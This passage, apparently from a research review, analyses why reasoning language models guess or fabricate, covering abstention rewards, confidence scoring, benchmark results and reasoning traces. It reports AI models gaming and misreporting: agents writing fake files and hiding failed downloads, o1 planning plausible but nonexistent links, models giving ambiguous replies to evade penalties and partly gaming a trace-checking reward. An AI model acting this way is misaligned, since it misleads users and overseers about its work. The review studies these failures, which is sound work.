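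The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, guessing does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained at that reward. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would answer everything until the threshold passed its average accuracy, then answer nothing. Granite, which got 46.8% right when it had to answer, comes close to this, abstaining on 7% of questions at a threshold of 37.5% and on 78% at 50%.

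Qwen changed more gradually, but at the highest reward its correct answers had fallen by 17 points compared with before training, as had its wrong answers. In effect, it began abstaining on questions it had been getting right about half the time, as a 65% threshold should make it do. Jha and colleagues describe moderate rewards as reducing errors without a severe loss of accuracy, which is a generous way to describe a 17-point loss. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

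Training Granite to abstain worked less well on competition mathematics. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of these problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained.

Jha and colleagues therefore tried teaching Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning, by training it on example answers that included "I don't know". One version used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the examples. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, Granite got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Another version used "I don't know" for the questions that Granite had originally got wrong. It worked less well, with 21.3% right, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% abstentions. Jha and colleagues suggest that its examples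 contained too many abstentions for the model to recover. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 0, this second version abstained on 96.1% of problems and got 1.9% right.

### Treating an abstention as correct

A binary reward can also encourage abstention if "I don't know" gets the higher score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a response scored 1 if it contradicted none of the web documents retrieved to check it, and 0 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it scored as high as a correct answer.

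They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on requests from real chatbot conversations. The table gives the larger model's results on PopQA, which covers both well-known and lesser-known subjects, and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The model was prompted to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Some of the figures are calculated from its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

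| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% |
| GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

The model kept most of its correct answers. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training. Training had therefore made the model more likely to abstain when allowed to, and had not reduced its factual knowledge.

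Under the threshold formula, a model trained with this reward should always abstain, because a wrong answer loses a point and a correct one earns no more than abstaining. Chen and colleagues prevent this by penalizing drift from the original model. In theory, such a penalty preserves the ratio of correct answers to abstentions on each question while making errors rarer. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts, answers wrongly in 90%, and abstains in the other 9%. If training removed all the errors, the model would abstain in 90% of attempts. It would keep answering questions that it usually gets right.

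When the penalty for drift was too weak, the model earned points by writing very short, uninformative replies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a version's score fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability.

The effect extended to longer answers. When the model wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims that disappeared were false. A different reward, in which a language model rated the overall quality of each response, raised the share of false claims in biographies from 76.2% to 80.4%. Guessed facts can therefore also become more common when grading rewards detail over accuracy, which is a different incentive from binary grading.

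Chen and colleagues' study is a less clean test of the guessing-incentive explanation than the three-level reward. They describe the checker as reading the entire response. If that includes the trace, the model would also lose its point for false statements there, and the trace-habit explanation would predict the same improvement. The study also has no comparison run with ordinary binary grading.

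### Rewards for recognizing unanswerable questions

With all the rewards so far, abstaining means that the model itself doesn't know the answer. *Abstain-R1* instead trains a 3-billion-parameter model to recognize questions that nobody could answer from the information given. About 30% of its reinforcement learning problems were unanswerable ones from Song and colleagues' dataset.

On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. Any other response earns 0. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. (Every response can also earn a point for its format, which is the only thing about the trace that the reward checks.)

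This reward discourages abstaining on hard but answerable problems even more than binary grading does. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable. It should abstain only if it is more than 60% sure that the problem is unanswerable, assuming it can say what is missing. If it can't, the threshold rises to 83%.

Before training, the model abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.8% of answerable ones, so its abstentions were a misleading guide to which questions were unanswerable. Training raised its abstention rate to 68.1% on unanswerable questions but only to 20.4% on answerable ones. The model also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

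That gain looks smaller next to a version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5% of answerable questions right but abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. With the penalty for needless abstention removed, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions, but also on 36.2% of answerable ones.

Part of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The model first learned from 4,600 worked examples, including reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-V3, and this alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 51.9%. So the examples had already shaped the model's traces, even though the reward didn't score their content. A version trained without the examples still reached 65.1% through reinforcement learning, but it could explain what was missing in only 8.5% of unanswerable questions.

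The researchers also raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training, by putting five example questions, one of them unanswerable, in the original model's prompt. Like Song and colleagues' repair, this result doesn't identify the original cause of the problem. The comparisons by Wei, Gao and their colleagues are stronger evidence because they also tested binary grading, the suspected cause, and abstention disappeared under it. These comparisons show that binary grading can eliminate abstention, but they don't measure how much of a released model's guessing comes from it. The models they used already got roughly half the questions wrong before the experiments began.

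### Rewards for honest confidence

A model that isn't sure could also give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. They scored the answer and q, but not the reasoning trace. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of (q − 1)² if the answer was correct and q² if it was wrong. This penalty, known as the Brier score, is lowest on average when q equals the model's actual chance of being right.

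If the model has a 30% chance of being right and states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, the same as under a one-point penalty for errors. If it states 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.09. A model that accurately states its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p². That is never negative, so this reward still favors giving a best guess over a response that can't earn a point, but it penalizes presenting the guess as fact.

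Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, could teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the model were 30% confident, an honest answer would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get 0.

One version of the model was trained with this confidence reward and another with binary grading. Each training question came with a set of paragraphs, which sometimes lacked the information needed to answer it. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with the confidence reward and 63.0% with binary grading. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.53 before training, 0.37 after binary training and 0.03 after training with the confidence reward. On six other sets of questions, binary training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the confidence reward narrowed it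 to 0.21.

Binary grading doesn't always make a model's confidence less accurate. On the training task, it raised accuracy closer to the model's inflated confidence. Confidence became less accurate on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed. A gap of 0.21 is still large, and these results cover only how confident the model says it is in its guesses, not whether it would abstain.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also grades a model's assessment of its own reasoning. The model writes its trace, then a short reflection on whether the conclusion is reliable, then its answer. It earns a point if the reflection is right about whether the trace's draft conclusion is correct, and loses a point if the reflection is wrong. A separate reward for abstaining works much like Gao and colleagues' adaptive one. The reward doesn't score individual reasoning steps, but the reflection part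 depends on the trace's conclusion, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the answer's grade.

Huang and colleagues' results show a limit of the three-level reward. They measured how often models judged their own incorrect answers to be reliable. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 39.0% of the time. After their own run of three-level training, it abstained on 15% of problems but judged 42.7% of its incorrect answers reliable. That share was 22.1% with training on reflections without abstentions, and 15.0% with training on both reflections and abstentions. Rewarding abstention alone apparently didn't make the model more honest about the answers it still gave. However, the comparison favors their method, because it trains the same kind of judgment that the measure tests.

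### Would these rewards stop false claims of action?

These experiments mostly grade responses as correct, wrong or abstaining. A correct answer therefore still counts as correct when the model also claims to have made a phone call that never happened, regardless of how much credit it gets for saying "I don't know".

Checking responses against documents may not stop a model from making false claims about its actions either. Chen and colleagues instruct their checker to give the full point to information that the documents neither support nor contradict. A web page about a café can contradict a false opening time, but it is very unlikely to contradict a model's false claim that it called the café. Their reward will therefore probably reduce guessed facts but leave most false claims about the model's actions unpenalized.

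Grading abstentions separately can also teach a model to give ambiguous replies. Gao and colleagues found that this happened when a language model alone judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention. The judge could count an ambiguous reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for an error. They fixed this by first searching responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the rest to the judge.

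The most relevant evidence on false claims of action comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests whether agents hide their failures from users. In one task, agents have to download a file but can't. Many agents wrote a fake version of the file. GPT-5 often did too, but it consistently added a statement that the file was synthetic, so the researchers classified it as honest.

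GPT-5 did markedly better than the other agents on two of the tasks. The researchers concluded that this was probably because of the specific measures against deception described in OpenAI's system card for the model. That is plausible, but GPT-5 differs from the other agents in many other ways.

If OpenAI's measures caused the change, they seem to have affected what GPT-5 disclosed more than what it did. It still often produced a file when it should have reported a failed download, but it no longer passed the file off as real.

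## Comparisons of released models: accuracy, errors and abstention

The training experiments changed one reward at a time, but mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Released models are the ones people use, and many are far larger. Their developers rarely disclose the rewards used in training, so the models' behavior is easier to measure than to explain.

### Two models that know about the same amount

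SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. A language model marks each response as correct, wrong or not answered. In their September 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI reasoning models on it. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

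o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. But if a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4, both lower than the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-mini ranks higher whenever the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points, because it gives only two fewer correct answers per 100 questions but 49 fewer wrong ones.

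For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues reran both models, first with the question alone and then with an added note that errors carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
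| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini abstained more in this run than in the earlier one, possibly because the settings differed. But the note moved it from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them, and it then got slightly more right than o4-mini. The two models seem to have about the same knowledge, so nearly all of the difference in their errors comes from when they answer and when they abstain.

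GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The note made it answer roughly another 62% of the questions, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Its extra guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the note.

This comparison supports one part of the guessing-incentive explanation, that a model can guess much less without knowing any less. It doesn't show that binary grading made o4-mini guess, or that a different reward made GPT-5-mini guess less. OpenAI made other changes between the two models, including the measures against deception described in GPT-5's system card, and nobody outside the company can rerun the training with only one of those changes.

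### A consistency check on four larger models

Kalai and colleagues also wanted to know whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they tested a simple one on four reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives its first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

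The test was run once with the question alone and once with an open rubric. The table gives each result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct, question only | Wrong, question only | Score when told errors are free | Score when told errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
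| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the question alone, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the open rubric, the check raised every model's score at each penalty Kalai and colleagues tried, including zero.

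At zero penalty, the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gain there comes from the second attempt, not from admitting ignorance. The check would also have helped even if the prompt hadn't stated the penalty. With a one-point penalty applied to questions that had no rubric, Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.43 without the check and 0.52 with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy scoring penalizes abstention, but weaker evidence that evaluators need to state the penalty. It also shows the scores a developer would see, but not what any developer decided.

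Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not repeat most of their wrong answers on a second attempt. A model with a firm false belief would probably repeat it, so these errors look like guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated more of its wrong answers, perhaps because it abstained on about a third of the questions and so left out its least certain guesses. The other three models abstained on 7% or less.

Some wrong answers aren't guesses about missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. Across eight setups with GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the names to choose from. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts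 separately. The researchers attribute the errors to associations from pretraining that make the model favour the more familiar match. Rewarding abstention would prevent few such errors unless the model had some sign that it might be wrong, and asking twice might well produce the same mistake.

### How far a stated penalty changes the answers

Kalai and colleagues used confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. With one exception, the models abstained more at each higher threshold. Stating a one-point penalty, without any consistency check, raised Grok 4's score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carried no penalty raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

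But the models abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above those levels of confidence.

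The guessing incentive easily explains why these models abstained more when the scoring favoured it. It explains the remaining errors less well, because the prompt had removed the incentive to guess. Binary grading could still be responsible indirectly. It never rewards accurate confidence, and Damani and colleagues found that binary training made a model's stated confidence less accurate on unfamiliar questions. A model with inflated confidence would answer too often even if it used the rubric to decide when to answer. This explanation depends on poor calibration, which the calculation in Observation 1 does not cover.

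The trace-habit explanation could also account for the remaining errors. A model that fills its trace with invented supporting details may become overconfident, whatever the prompt says about penalties. Comparing the same model's confidence before and after it reasons, or switching its reasoning off, could test this. Kalai and colleagues did neither, so the excess confidence could come from the trace habit, binary grading or pretraining.

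These models responded to the rubric but still scored below zero. The results count against both a fixed habit of answering and reliable maximization of expected score. Both conclusions apply only to guessed facts, since every SimpleQA question has an answer and the grader doesn't check for false claims to have taken an action.

### A benchmark that penalizes errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of the same behaviour, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the right answer is 24.8 and "25" counts as partially correct. The models have no search or other tools, and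 are instructed that abstaining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if they are confident.

The benchmark has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and has a one-point penalty built in. The hallucination rate is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

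This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no more errors than before.

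A low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny non-reasoning model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Its rate was probably this low because it hardly ever attempted an answer. The net score partly avoids this problem, since a model that abstains on every question scores 0.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above 0. The models were instructed to answer only when confident, but Jackson and colleagues report that all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions. The exception attempted 42%. So the overconfidence that Kalai and colleagues found in four models was common across the industry.

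### Results to late 2026

Early on, the most accurate models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models, at 39%, but GPT-5 got 81% of the remaining questions wrong and Grok 4 got 64% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was 36% accurate but had the best net score because it made fewer errors.

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a net score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's, which implies that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate well above 80%. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third by net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

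In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set, removing questions that had become too easy. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the start of November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores from the old and new sets aren't directly comparable.

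In the table, values marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Date and question set | Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ≈49% | ≈−10 | 81% |
| November 2025, original | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈31% | 4.8 | ≈49% |
| April 2026, original | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | ≈37% | 20 | ≈86% |
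| September 2026, original | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | ≈24% | 43 | ≈73% |
| November 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ≈22% | 46 | ≈69% |
| November 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | ≈59% | ≈5% | 54 | 11% |

The last two rows resemble the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, but these models answer far more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new set. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about nine percentage points fewer questions correctly and about 17 points fewer incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about half a point. At a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

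Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its caution evidently reduced the number of correct answers, although some of the shortfall may be due to missing knowledge.

Gemini 3 Pro left only about 1% of SimpleQA questions unanswered in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, while Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon abstained or gave a partial answer on about 37% of the new AA-Omniscience questions. The prompts differed, and only the AA-Omniscience prompt asked for caution, but Gemini 3 Pro also guessed heavily on the original version of that test. A leading model can evidently combine wide knowledge with a low rate of guessing, which counts against any claim that reasoning models must fabricate facts. The change fits the guessing-incentive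 explanation if Google changed its rewards, but some other part of training could have produced the same numbers by making the model better at judging its own confidence.

Leaderboards have also changed a little. Kalai and colleagues complained that tests of hallucination rarely count towards the main ones. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. With these weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate gains from answering one more question, rather than abstaining, only if it is more than about 59% confident. But several other tests in the index still give credit only for success. On HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, any guess that might be right is worth making.

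Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the index, that gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. An ordinary answer key would miss such an invented statement. This grading is closer to the kind that could discourage models from claiming actions they didn't take, though it checks documents against source files, not against what the model did.

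### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

OpenAI's PersonQA figures for o1 and o3 can't settle this question, because both are reasoning models. The figures do show that o3 was more accurate than o1, and they suggest that it abstained less. If OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer on 37% of them, compared with only 8% for o3. Of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, o1 would have answered about 30% wrongly and o3 about 80%, which is how AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate.

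Studies comparing types of training have reached conflicting results, including the two on reinforcement learning after supervised training. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Yao and others found that combining the two stages reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. The survey also cites Zhao and others, who found that giving models more time to reason didn't reliably make their answers more factual. Hu and colleagues conclude that growing evidence points to more hallucination in reasoning models, but that it remains disputed whether this applies to models with full post-training.

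If a full training process does reduce hallucination, an outcome reward can't be enough on its own to make a model fabricate more. The supervised stage might teach a model when to abstain, as the worked examples did in *Abstain-R1*. But supervised training isn't a reliable safeguard, because in Song and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reduced abstention even in the two models already trained to follow instructions.

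Part of the disagreement arises because the studies count different behaviours. Yin and colleagues found more fabrication with reasoning when a tool was missing, while *HalluWorld*, which doesn't test missing tools, found little or no change. Both results can be right if reasoning makes models more likely to claim actions they didn't take, but not more likely to make other false statements. AA-Omniscience can't resolve this because it tests neither missing tools nor unanswerable questions.

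Averages over many released models are hard to interpret even for guessed facts. In November 2025, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that doesn't write a reasoning trace by default, had a better net score on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model with higher scores for general ability. The two models come from different companies and differ in their data and in every stage of training, so this comparison doesn't prove that reasoning causes fabrication. On the newer question set, the rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is much wider than most differences researchers have found between reasoning and ordinary models.

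Differences in model size also complicate these comparisons. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come partly from its size, which Elon Musk had put at three trillion parameters. Because the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, a larger model that knows more can have a higher rate without making more errors. It can also have a lower rate if it correctly answers questions that it would otherwise have guessed wrong.

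Comparing a company's models over time removes some of these differences, but the important one, how the models were trained, can remain. Anthropic had the three lowest hallucination rates at the benchmark's launch, and a year later Google's Gemini 4 models had the two lowest. Either company may have changed its rewards, its training questions, its examples of abstention or the instructions it trains models to follow. To isolate the effect of binary grading, a developer would have to publish the same model's abstention rates just before and just after outcome-based reinforcement learning, along with the reward it used.

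## Evidence from reasoning traces: false steps, planned bluffs and invented tool use

A model's answers show that it fabricates, but not where the fabrication began. If the trace-habit explanation is right, reasoning traces should contain many false statements, outcome rewards should preserve or multiply them, and scoring the traces should make the answers more truthful. The evidence for these predictions is mixed. In some traces, a model notes that it lacks an answer and then plans a convincing one, which looks more like a response to a grader than a habit.

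### False steps before false answers

Li and Ng (2025) make the fullest case for the trace-habit explanation in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests. TruthfulQA and the Chinese HalluQA consist of open questions, and another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must choose the correct one of two candidate answers. The table shows error rates calculated from the published scores.

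| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 47.0% → 54.8% | 29.4% → 48.2% | 40.9% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% → 93.1% | 61.6% → 88.4% | 68.0% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6% → 91.2% | 63.3% → 85.4% | 87.8% → 95.4% |

The reasoning model did worse in every comparison, but some of its error rates are oddly high. A model that didn't know the answers would get about 50% wrong on HaluEval-QA by guessing at random, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 88.4% wrong. Either it systematically preferred the false candidate or many of its responses contained no usable choice. Li and Ng mention incomplete outputs among the causes of R1's errors, so the rates probably include some failures that aren't fabrications.

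They took 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and sorted R1's errors by hand. Most came from a mistake in an intermediate step. In the next largest group, the reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong. In other cases, R1 had what it needed for the right answer but kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one.

Li and Ng suggest that R1 makes mistakes in its steps because outcome rewards ignore them. The sorting can't establish this, because when a model reasons before it answers, most wrong answers will follow a wrong step, whatever training caused that step. The sample also leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. The trace-habit explanation doesn't easily account for the errors that followed correct reasoning, because R1 can't have copied a false answer from a trace that reached the right one.

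Their theoretical analysis consists of three theorems about binary rewards:

- Rare successes make learning erratic. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its updates is proportional to p(1 − p). Li and Ng call this extremely high when p is small, but it actually peaks at p = 0.5. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average update, which is proportional to (1 − p)/p. That ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%.
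- A model must keep its responses varied to find rare correct answers, and varied responses include more false ones. The proof assumes that every untried response keeps some minimum probability, so this describes what successful training would need more than what training does.
- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a correction, because all its scores are zero.

None of the theorems treats the trace separately from the answer. They help explain why binary rewards can fail to remove errors, but not why a model would learn to repeat a false step. Atmakuru and Goyal tracked individual false statements through training, which provides much better evidence on that question.

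False steps may also matter for unanswerable questions. Ravikumar describes a benchmark by Kirichenko and others on which reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models. When models had more room to reason, they used it to make up the missing context. That fits the trace-habit explanation, but a model that had learned always to answer would also need to invent a premise.

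### Scoring the steps

Li and Ng then added a score for the reasoning trace to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer. A checker compared each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages attached to the question and gave it 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The trace's score was the average over its sentences. The method also adjusted the training signal for individual sentences, making contradicted sentences less likely even in successful responses and supported sentences more likely even in failed ones.

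With this training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model went from 48.0% to 83.0% correct on HaluEval-QA and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA. Some of that gain could come from any training on factual questions, but the new method also did better on HaluEval-QA than ordinary GRPO on the same mixture of factual and mathematical questions, and its traces were more factual at about the same length. More frequent abstention can't explain the improvement, since HaluEval-QA asks for a choice between two answers. These results support the idea that more factual reasoning steps lead to more correct answers.

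But the reward also changed the incentive to guess. Suppose a share f of the sentences in a trace depend on the guess, and the passages support them if the guess is right and contradict them if it is wrong. Suppose the other sentences are neutral. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for guessing is p(1 + f) − (1 − p)f. Abstaining with a neutral trace gets 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward only when p is above f/(1 + 2f). That threshold is 0 under binary grading, but here it is about 17% if a quarter of the sentences depend on the guess and 33% if all of them do.

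The reward was designed to reduce false steps in reasoning traces, but it also removed the incentive for long-shot guesses, so either effect could explain fewer guessed facts on an open test like TruthfulQA. The reward reinforces recall of true facts, too, and provides a training signal on questions the model always gets wrong. Like Chen and colleagues' document check, it would probably do little about false claims to have taken an action, which the passages neither support nor contradict.

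### A cleaner test in chemistry

Computers can easily check statements about molecules. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked claims about functional groups, which are characteristic clusters of atoms such as carboxylic acids. They counted a claim in the trace as fabricated if the group was not in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer.

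One study followed a model called Chem-R through its training. Before it learned any chemistry, 34.7% of the checked claims in its reasoning traces were fabricated. Supervised training lowered this to 22.1%, and outcome-based reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 22.6%.

The GRPO calculation in the theory section predicts roughly this result if false statements are equally common in correct and failed responses, and they nearly were. On the task of identifying a molecule from a description, Chem-R's traces had an average fabrication score of 6.4 out of 100 when the answer was right and 6.8 when it was wrong. About 31% of its exactly correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim. This is better evidence for Transluce's suggestion that nothing discourages false statements in traces than for the stronger claim that rewards make them more common.

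The researchers then continued Chem-R's training with a different reward, which gave a correct answer credit for accuracy only if the trace contained no fabrication. The fabrication rate fell to 4.3%. Unlike Li and Ng's reward, this one doesn't make a wrong guess worse than an abstention, because neither earns credit for accuracy.

Removing most of the false statements from the traces left performance on the chemistry tasks about the same. If those statements were a major source of false answers, the answers should have improved noticeably. This result may not apply to questions about facts such as birthdays, because a molecule is a different kind of answer. The model may also have partly gamed the new reward. The checker accepts any claim that matches the model's own answer, so the model could write down a molecule early and then describe it. The share of traces containing the complete answer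 rose from 14% to 22%.

### What distilled models copy

Distilled models scored worst in Li and Ng's comparison. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models to imitate about 800,000 responses based on R1's long reasoning. This training didn't grade the smaller models' own answers, so binary grading can't have affected them directly. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also found that distillation alone increased hallucination.

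The smaller models were trained to imitate R1's answers as well as its traces, including any guesses, so their fabrication may not come from the traces. If R1 rarely abstains, a model that imitates it will rarely abstain either. The smaller models also store fewer facts than R1. When R1 correctly answers an obscure question, training on that example leads a smaller model to answer similar questions confidently, even when it lacks the facts.

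The scores give some support to this second possibility. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model got 80.3% of TruthfulQA questions wrong, compared with 93.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Missing knowledge would produce that pattern, although larger models might also be better at following the format. One test would be to train one student model on R1's answers alone and another on the same answers with their traces. If the traces teach models to fabricate, the second student should fabricate more.

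### Planned bluffs

OpenAI's system card for o1 describes a case in which a user asked for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its trace that it couldn't retrieve web addresses, so it should format plausible ones. It then listed sources with links that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.8% of o1-preview's responses as deceptive. In 0.38% of responses, the trace contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. Most of these cases involved requests for references that it couldn't check without a search tool.

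The trace suggests that the model was prepared to make up links, because the phrase "actual or plausible links" appears just before a statement that the model can't retrieve any. This evidence isn't conclusive, since "plausible" can mean "reasonable" and a model can remember a real web address without looking it up.

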